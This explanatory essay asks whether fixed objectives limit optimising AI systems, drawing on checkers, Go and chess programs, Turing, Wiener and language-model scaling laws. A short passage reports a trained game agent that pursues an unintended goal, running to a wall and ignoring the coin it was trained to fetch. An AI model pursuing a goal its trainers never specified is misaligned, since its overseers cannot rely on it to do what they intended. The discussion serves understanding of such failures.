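# Whether fixed objectives limit the capabilities of optimising AI systems

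## What would it mean for a fixed objective to limit a machine's abilities?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often work by optimisation. People write a rule that scores results as better or worse, and a computer searches for results that score higher. In many such systems the rule is fixed, and the system cannot change it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this limits what the machines can do because, unlike people, they cannot revise their aims. Others think the rule determines only what counts as success, not how much success a machine achieves.

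Chess is the standard illustration. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne worked out a chess program on paper, before any computer could run it. It played poorly, whereas today's best programs beat every human player. The goal throughout has been checkmate, which is set by the rules of chess and not by the programs.

An *objective* is a rule that scores a system's outputs or outcomes as better or worse. In chess, for example, a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. The objective is *fixed* when the system cannot change it and its makers leave it unchanged while the system learns or acts. An *optimiser* is a process that searches among possible outputs, actions or programs for ones that score higher. *Capability* is how well a system can achieve an outcome, measured on a stated task under stated conditions. A claim that a system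 is strong at chess, for example, should specify its opponents and the time allowed per move.

Let J(s) be the average score that a strategy s earns against a given set of opponents. Fixing J also fixes the ranking of all strategies and the highest score that any of them could reach, J\*. Which strategy an optimiser finds, and so its shortfall, J\* − J(s), still depends on how the machine searches, how much it can store and how long it has practised. A fixed objective certainly sets one limit, because no strategy can score above J\*, but in a rich game that limit is remote. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel estimated that exploring every path through checkers (draughts) would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

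Samuel had written a checkers program of his own, and its design shows how a machine can improve at a goal it cannot alter. The final goal in checkers is to leave the opponent unable to move. A program that could see to the end of the game would need no other test. Samuel's could not, so it looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it found there and worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

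V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as the difference in the number of pieces, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. Samuel described the lightly weighted features as intermediate goals, because achieving them indicates that the more heavily weighted terms will eventually rise. A goal that a system pursues for its own sake is now called a *final goal*, and one it pursues as a step towards a final goal is called a *subgoal*. Learning changed the weights, and therefore the program's subgoals, but did not change the final goal Samuel had set.

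Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term himself instead of leaving it to learning, so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and practice could only make it better at giving pieces away. He counted the sign among the instructions that define the machine's task. The sign determines what the program gets better at, but not how much better it can get.

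In checkers, two kings against one king is a won position in nearly every arrangement. If a program gives all won positions the same score, its scores don't distinguish a move that finishes the game from one that wastes time, and it may wander indefinitely among won positions. Samuel kept the same goal but changed the program's score, shrinking it slightly for each move of distance from the result, so that the program took the shortest route when ahead and the longest when behind. Several of his early attempts at machine learning failed because they lacked this adjustment.

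### Training score, pursued goal and assigned task

A "fixed objective" can mean the score engineers use in training, the goal the trained system pursues, or the task a user sets. These are nearly the same in Samuel's program, because it recomputes its score at every move and picks the move that scores best, but they differ in later systems.

The *training objective* is the score that a training procedure uses to adjust a model's internal numbers. For a language model in its first stage of training, the score measures how much probability the model gave to the word that came next in a text. Once training ends, the finished model need not contain any copy of the score. The training objective is also different from the task a user sets. Somebody may ask the same model to translate a contract and later to find an error in a computer program. The task changes between these requests without any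 change to the objective the model was trained on.

It is harder to establish what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. Suppose engineers train a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs along a course and fetches a coin. After the program acts, it receives a *reward*, a number that training pushes it to increase. The reward is one when the character touches the coin and zero otherwise. In every training course, the coin lies at the far right, against a wall. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to reward. On these courses, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" produce the same moves and earn the same reward, so the training procedure has no basis for favouring the first.

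The engineers now put the coin on a ledge in the middle of the course. A program with the first tendency fetches it, while a program with the second runs past it to the wall, clearing every obstacle on the way. The second program still runs and jumps as well as before, but it doesn't pursue the coin, even though the coin was always its training objective.

People arguing about whether fixed objectives limit AI systems often treat a fact about one kind of objective as evidence about another. If a model was trained only to predict the next word, its makers scored it on nothing else. It does not follow that the model has one unchangeable goal of predicting words, or that it can take up only one kind of task. Similarly, a model's ability to switch readily between tasks at a user's request does not show that it can choose its own final goals. Claims about the training score, the goal the model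 pursues and the task it is assigned each need separate evidence.

### What kind of limit?

"Limit" is as ambiguous as "fixed". The simplest version is the *skill claim*, that a machine given a fixed objective cannot outperform the people who set it or supplied its examples. One good counterexample is enough to refute this universal claim, and checkers provided one early. Samuel reported that his program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a later version won a game against the Connecticut state champion, then ranked fourth in the country. One win does not prove mastery, but the program only had to play better than Samuel to refute the skill claim.

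A general argument for expecting such results came from Ashby (1956), in which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby treated intelligence largely as selection. As an editor's introduction to his papers explains the idea, generating possible moves or answers is easy, and picking out the right ones is hard. A person who builds a machine to do the picking can get more selection out of it than they put into building it. How far this goes in practice, and what role self-play has, depend on how the machine trains and who checks the results.

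The *generality claim* is that a machine given a fixed objective cannot become capable at many kinds of task. Samuel's checkers program did not refute it. He distinguished two routes to machine learning: a randomly connected network that learns through reward and punishment, which should lead to general-purpose machines, and a highly organised program designed to learn only certain specific things. He took the second route because it was feasible on the computers of the day, and accepted that the program would need reprogramming for each new application. It could weigh features of a checkerboard because Samuel had given it those features. Since the program was narrow by design, its narrowness is little evidence about whether a fixed goal makes a machine narrow.

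The last claim, the *originality claim*, is that a machine given a fixed objective cannot originate new concepts, questions or aims as people do. It could be true even if the other two were false. A machine that proved any theorem it was given faster than any mathematician, but never proposed a theorem worth proving, would refute the skill claim for mathematics but not the originality claim. Similarly, a machine that handled a thousand kinds of office work, each slightly worse than the people who assigned it, would count against the generality claim but not the skill claim. Anyone who cites a chess result as proof that fixed objectives impose no limits, or a chess program's inability to cook as proof that they do, has moved from one claim to another without an argument.

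### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea that a machine can return only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She held that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

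Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated Lovelace's objection as one of nine to the possibility of thinking machines. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words do not rule out a machine that thinks for itself, though the evidence she had gave her no reason to expect one. He then added an argument that Lovelace and Babbage had probably not considered. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could be programmed to imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine could originate something, the Engine could too.

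Turing then considered other wordings of the objection. One was that machines never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Another was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency."

Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has originated something, though, and Turing partly conceded this. In his example, he guessed that two voltages were equal, forgot that this was a guess, and was then surprised by the result. That kind of surprise comes from the engineer's haste. Turing expected critics to reply that the creative act was his own and reflected no credit on the machine, and he did not claim to have silenced them. His stronger argument is that people wrongly assume, as he wrote, that when a fact is presented to a mind,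 all its consequences spring into that mind at the same moment. Someone who knows the rules of chess completely may have no idea what the best move is. If working out consequences takes real work, then a machine can do more of it than the person who supplied the premises, and a machine that we gave the rules may still play better than we do.

Turing also explained why the generality claim seems obvious. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for a narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be narrow. Turing thought this was a poor induction from a small sample. He foresaw programs that would observe the results of their own behaviour and modify themselves "to achieve some purpose more effectively", which describes a program changing itself to serve a fixed purpose.

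In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture that *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His evidence was IBM's checkers programs. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction (Samuel's own figure was lower), they were markedly better at the game than the person who had programmed them. He attributed this to learning from past games. A rigid machine always applies the same weights to the same features, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning machine stops from time to time, works out which weights would have corresponded best to games won rather than lost,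 and resumes play with those.

Wiener also said that the programs unquestionably showed originality, both in their tactics and in the detailed weighting of their strategy, though he admitted that the repertory of factors they could consider might be rigid. Samuel had supplied the list of features, and finding better weights for them is much less than forming a new concept of what matters in checkers. Wiener therefore had good evidence against the skill claim but much less against the originality claim.

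He also noticed that the machines were clumsy in the endgame, where the board is nearly empty and getting into position matters more than direct attack. He attributed this to their using the same strategy at every stage, and suggested a second round of exploration to find a policy for the endgame. The goal would stay the same, since the aim is still to win. The machines were limited by a fixed strategy, which would be easy to mistake for a limit imposed by the fixed objective.

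Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle of that line, which shows that Samuel was answering Wiener directly. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from those by rules the programmer specified.

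This seems odd, because Samuel, who insisted that nothing new comes out of a machine, had announced the year before that his program could learn to beat him. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, without the correct weights or even, for most features, the correct signs. He had also chosen not to add standard openings and other human know-how. The program still produced good moves that Samuel had not known.

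Samuel and Wiener don't contradict each other, because they meant different things by "put in". Samuel was speaking of where a machine's intentions come from. He chose winning as the program's goal, and everything it did to win followed from procedures he had written. Wiener was speaking of performance, and the program performed better than Samuel did. Wiener also assumed that a machine's purpose comes from outside. His most famous warning is that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire, and his example is a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. He and Samuel disagreed about danger. Wiener thought that people might understand a fast machine too late to stop it, even if they had given it every purpose it had.

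Samuel held to his position for the rest of his career. Reviewing an earlier, calmer paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writings an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He also observed that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to belong to people, and he endorsed Wiener's older view that the dangers of machines do not come from their having a will of their own. He evidently thought machines could become more capable while still having their purposes set by people.

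His account needs one amendment for systems that learn as the coin-fetching program did, because training can leave a system with a goal that nobody specified. The engineers never intended the program to run to the wall, and once the coin has moved, running there doesn't help achieve what they did intend. It isn't a malfunction in the ordinary sense either, since every part of the program works as built. Even so, the system did not choose its goal after reflection, which is what those who make the originality claim usually have in mind.

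Samuel's principle would remain true of a machine that outperformed everyone at everything, as long as people had set its final goal. It therefore cannot support the skill claim or the generality claim by itself. Concluding that a machine's abilities are limited because people set its goal requires the further premise that a machine can have some abilities only if it can set or revise its own aims. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for a premise of this kind in the case of general intelligence.

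## How can a machine with an unchanging goal surpass the people who set it?

Deutsch's premise is about general intelligence, so a program that plays one board game cannot settle it. Game programs can settle the claim about skill, though, and later ones play far better than Samuel's did without anyone having changed what counts as a win.

Doing slightly better than chance on a given objective takes little skill, and getting near the top may take a great deal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the difference. List every outcome that could have occurred, and rank the list by the objective. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the optimiser reached, and divide by the length of the list. The *optimisation power*, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

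optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

An optimiser that reaches the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. One that reaches the best 1 in 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, scores 20 bits. The second target is 1,024 times smaller and lies at the top of the same ranking of outcomes.

A chess game has only three results, so counting results would be a poor way to measure a player's skill. Yudkowsky's measure also works on plans, ranked by how well each would do on average, which amounts to ranking strategies by the score J(s). Almost every possible chess strategy is about as bad as picking moves at random. A beginner's strategy is therefore already in a tiny top fraction of the ranking, and a grandmaster's is in a far smaller one, but many strategies still rank above the grandmaster's.

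The number of bits depends on how one counts the possibilities, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. It also measures how good a result is, but not how hard it was to get. One reader objected that it leaves out how many attempts the optimiser made. Another pictured a landscape in which height stands for quality. Climbing a single smooth hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally rare among all the points.

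Yudkowsky touches on effort when he discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers only had to do their work once, and the machine then searched afresh in every game. Such repeated searching is one way people can get more selection out of a machine than they put into it, as Ashby expected.

### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built it to play Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a procedure that combines a learned evaluation, a search, and games the program plays against itself.

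The evaluation comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. The parameters start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move the program simulates 1,600 ways the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Within a simulation it steps from position to position, choosing the move with the highest Q + U each time. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus steers the search towards moves with a high P and then, as N grows, towards moves it has tried less often.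 When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move along the path. The program is most likely to play the move that the simulations chose most often.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, which the program records as z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

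where π is the set of move probabilities that came out of the search. The first term is large when the network misjudged the winner. The second is large when the network gave little probability to the moves that the search preferred. The third discourages extreme parameter values. The adjusted network then plays both sides of the next games.

The loop works because a search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose without searching. Once the network has learned to suggest those moves, the next search starts from better suggestions and finds even stronger ones. The process also uses the recorded winners, which are determined by the rules of Go. Without them, the network could learn to match the search perfectly even when the search was wrong.

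The formula for l and the rule for deciding who won stay the same throughout training. The people who supplied that rule only needed to recognise a win in a finished game, which takes far less skill than winning. They also designed the network, the search and the training method, but they did not tell the machine which Go moves are good.

Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength. If a program practises only against one weak player, then once it wins every game, the results no longer distinguish an excellent strategy from an adequate one, just as Samuel's program could not tell apart won positions that had the same score. A novice that plays only a champion loses whatever it tries, so its results don't show which strategies are better either. When the same network plays both sides, the games stay close enough for a small improvement to affect who wins. Silver and Hassabis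 (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a cycle in which each round of training makes the program slightly stronger, the stronger program produces better games, and those games train a more accurate network.

A program's success rate against itself cannot measure this progress, because one copy loses whenever the other wins and the average stays at one half however strong they become. DeepMind therefore tracked improvement by playing different versions against each other and against older programs.

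In games played after three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play included the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once in balanced games. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It learned long "ladder" captures much later in its training, although they are among the first things people learn.

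### From Lee Sedol to Stockfish

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, learned first from expert games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

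Most moves that people almost never play are bad, so rarity alone does not make a move good. Move 37 matters because AlphaGo chose it despite the estimate that a human would almost never play it. A program that played the likeliest human move would have passed it over, but AlphaGo's search scored moves by how likely they were to lead to a win. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable by Google's estimate, and it won him the game. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, sets a higher standard for true invention than either move met. He says a system would have to devise a game as deep as Go.

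After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. At 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. This network beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

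Chess was a harder test of the method, because engineers had been refining chess programs for decades. The leading engine, Stockfish, still scored positions much as Samuel's program had, with a weighted sum of features that people had chosen. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero, a more general form of AlphaGo Zero, overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. That figure somewhat understates the computation involved, since 5,000 chips were generating games in parallel. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging positions better and choosing more carefully which ones to examine.

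The chess publisher ChessBase was sceptical. The two programs had run on different hardware, and 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins had come with the white pieces, an unusually lopsided split. In separate matches that began from set openings, it sometimes lost with Black. In one line of the Sicilian Defence it won 3 games, lost 7 and drew 40.

A longer contest addressed much of this criticism. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the computer world championship. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

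### How large the lead is

Chess players and engine testers compare strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a lead of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. With a lead of 800, the exponent is −2 and E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten.

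DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a final rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master a rating of 4,858. That 327-point gap predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 that AlphaGo Zero won. AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search. When its network did not look ahead and simply played the move it assigned the highest probability, it was rated only 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

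Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player, was rated 2804 in December, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engines are rated on separate lists. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), from the volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4103 in February. With a gap of 1,299 points, the Elo formula predicts an expected score of 0.9994 for the engine, which means Carlsen would draw roughly one game in 900 and lose the rest.

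That prediction can't be taken literally. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the CCRL testers could add 500 points to every engine without changing any prediction about games between engines. Human ratings come from games between humans, and the two scales can't be aligned without enough games between humans and engines. This CCRL list also covers fast games of Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The list shows that Stockfish is far stronger than the typical engine, but estimating the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen requires other evidence.

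When Stockfish 11 was released in 2020, its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core computer it could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours for a game, Stockfish would have about seven seconds. The estimate is not a match result, but the engine has become stronger since.

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was much smaller than people often implied when they said it had "crushed" Stockfish in their first match. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, scoring 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 100. Its score in the thousand-game match corresponds to a lead of only about 52. Games between very strong chess programs often end in draws, which keep such gaps small. Stockfish 11, which still used a handcrafted evaluation, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost the first match, according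 to its developers. It was therefore probably stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017, though rating gaps measured under different test conditions don't add up exactly.

Self-play is one route among several. Stockfish's volunteers propose changes to the program, run large numbers of test games and keep the changes that win more. Later versions also added a neural network to evaluate positions. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more, with over three times as many wins as losses when the two versions played pairs of games. The rule for who wins a chess game stayed the same throughout.

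### Races and algorithms

Board games suit this kind of training unusually well because their rules are exact and they are easy to practise. Drone racing is less exact, because motors, air and cameras behave imperfectly, but a race still has a clear winner. In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champion pilots in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. A neural network trained by trial and error in simulation controlled its motors directly. Its engineers did not need to fly that well themselves; they only had to specify that the drone should pass through the gates quickly without crashing.

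DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, searches among computer programs instead of moves. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system makes further changes to the programs that score best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, a discovery Hassabis compares to move 37. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49, and specialists had tried for decades to find a method that needs fewer.

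### Perfect play

Perfect play is the limit of skill in a game such as checkers or chess. Because these games have no dice or hidden cards, every position has a definite value, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake. Solving a game usually means proving the value of its starting position and finding a strategy that secures at least that result against any opponent.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. The team calculated the exact value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the opening until they reached positions whose values they already had. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof took a small fraction of the work Samuel had estimated, because he assumed exploring every path through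 the game. Many paths lead to the same position, and once one reply refutes a move, the other replies need not be searched.

Hiroki Takizawa's *Othello Is Solved* (2023) found that perfect play also leads to a draw in Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ in checkers. Chess has about 10⁴⁷, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and Go about 10¹⁷⁰. Nobody has solved either game. Experts believe that perfect chess is also a draw, which would explain why top engines draw so many of their games.

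The rules of checkers and Othello set an absolute limit on what a system with the fixed objective of winning can achieve. No improvement in hardware or learning will let it force a win against a perfect opponent. People face the same limit, and being able to change their aims would not help them force a win.

Perfect play guarantees a result against every opponent, but it may not get the highest score against a particular one. A checkers program that picked at random among moves that preserve the draw would never lose, but it might draw with weak players whom a good player would beat. A strategy that scores almost nothing against most players may also be nearly unbeatable against one. Wiener made a similar point in 1960. He saw no reason to suppose that the theoretically perfect policy is best against an opponent with limitations, and he cited Nelson and Napoleon, who fought according to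 what they knew of the enemy's weaknesses.

### Superhuman programs that amateurs can beat

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found strategies of that kind for Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they attacked KataGo, an open-source program trained mainly by self-play. They kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program with one objective, to beat it. This program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any human.

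The attacker beat KataGo even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It mainly won by building a small, secure group of stones, inducing KataGo to surround the group with a ring, and then surrounding that ring. KataGo misjudged the danger to its ring until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program on an online server.

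A single number such as an Elo rating cannot represent these results because they form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo against opponents who play Go in the ordinary way, including nearly every human who has faced it, but it does not mean that no human can win.

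KataGo lost these games because self-play had rarely produced such rings, so it had little practice at judging them. A player that practises against itself may never learn to escape a trap it never sets. A person can notice a trap and rethink the whole approach, but KataGo's failure to do so was not the fault of its fixed objective. The rules scored the games as losses, and a strategy that avoided the trap would have scored higher under the same rules.

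More training has helped, though less than one might expect. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new attackers against each defended program. The attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on the added positions. They won 81% against a version that had gone through nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The researchers also tested a program with a different type of neural network, in case the flaw lay in the usual design, and it lost 78% of its games. The defences stopped some known attacks, but new attackers found other ways to exploit mostly the same weakness with rings.

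Unlike ordinary opponents, an attacker of this kind can play the same frozen program as often as it likes while the program learns nothing from its losses. The machines with rigid weights that Wiener described had the same weakness. This is a reason not to freeze a system's strategy while opponents study it, and a program can keep learning without any change to its objective.

### What people have learned from the machines

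People have learned a good deal from watching game programs, which suggests that the programs do more than calculate faster. After studying thousands of AlphaZero's games, the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described a style unlike that of any traditional engine. AlphaZero gave less weight to having more pieces than the opponent and would sacrifice pieces early for an advantage that appeared only much later.

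In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied how superhuman AI affected professional Go players. They used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to make more moves that had no earlier record in the same situation, and these new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

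*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites this as evidence that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it, and counts AlphaGo as an open-ended system partly for that reason. However, Shin's team measured the quality of moves in games between people, not win rates against AlphaGo. A rise in quality also does not show that the players understood why the new moves were good, since a professional can memorise a program's openings.

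People have difficulty imitating strong chess engines, because the engines often choose moves that people would not. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared Stockfish with human players and found that the engine picked the move the person had made only 33 to 41% of the time. An engine's move helps someone improve only if it comes with a pattern that the person can recognise in other positions.

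Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract such patterns in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched the internal activity of AlphaZero's network for directions that correspond to a consistent way of choosing between plans. They kept those that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from a few examples. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. With only four players and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice.

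## Does training on human examples hold a system to human level?

AlphaZero never saw a human game, and the rules of chess determined which of its own games it had won. Language models, by contrast, are trained on enormous quantities of text, nearly all written by people, and scored on how well they predict it. The score does not measure whether a statement is true or a chess move is good. A model with a perfect score would apparently imitate people perfectly, and so be just as capable as the people it imitates. If so, the skill claim might hold for systems that learn from human examples, even though it fails for systems that learn from the rules of a game.

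### What next-word prediction measures

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its *loss* on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

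People are worse than language models at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess passages of web text one token at a time. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size beat every participant. Practice barely helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored about the average. Some of the gap may come from tokens that split words in odd places, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

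A model that predicted text only as well as people do would therefore be a poor language model. But a model that predicts text better than people do does not necessarily outperform them at other tasks. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model may predict well partly because it stores more general knowledge than a person, and may still plan badly.

To find out how the loss falls as models grow, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted the results with a formula:

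L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss from limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so L approaches E.

DeepMind's estimate of E was 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, and obtained 1.82 from data they reconstructed from DeepMind's published chart. With their values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, has a predicted loss of

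L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Making both the model and the training text ten times larger reduces this to about 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032, or 1.89.

E is the entropy of the text, meaning the average loss of an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. Even that predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, the best possible prediction gives each result a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. An E of 1.82 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that E is a property of the text and not of the model. The formula contains no measure of human skill. A predictor that reached E would use every clue in the preceding text, including those no human reader would notice.

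Nobody knows E exactly, and its estimated value depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the DeepMind formula with a rival that puts the floor for computer code near zero, on the grounds that a long enough passage in a finite collection of text occurs only once and so has only one continuation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a different unit, for one set of texts. The best model there scored 0.638, about 8% above the floor. A small gap in average loss can still hide a large gap in ability, because most tokens are easy to predict and the decisive step in a proof may take up only a few tokens among thousands.

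The limit also varies by task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the answer that the question can remove. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, the question determines the answer, so the ceiling is a perfect score. When a question leaves out necessary facts, supplying them from a document or a search raises the ceiling. In creative writing, the "right" text depends on taste, so some uncertainty remains no matter which model is used. That ceiling applies only to matching a particular target text and does not limit how good a story can be.

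### Predicting a text and writing it

Predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) makes this argument about GPTs, the family of language models that includes GPT-3. One of its examples is a text that gives the product of two prime numbers before the primes themselves.

Suppose a line on a web page reads "8633 = 89 × 97". Its writer chose 89 and 97, multiplied them and printed the product first. A predictor that has read "8633 =" must find the factors, whereas it would only have to multiply if the primes came first. If we treat each number as one token, a predictor that knows only that the next number is a two-digit prime can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them, for a loss of ln 21, or about 3.0. A predictor that can factorise gives almost all its probability to 89 and has almost no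 loss. The writer's computer could still multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but finding them from their product is enormously harder.

Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists write a paper's results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the text that comes before them. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Someone can make a mistake in a calculation without understanding it, but a model needs a good account of how that person calculates to predict that particular mistake.

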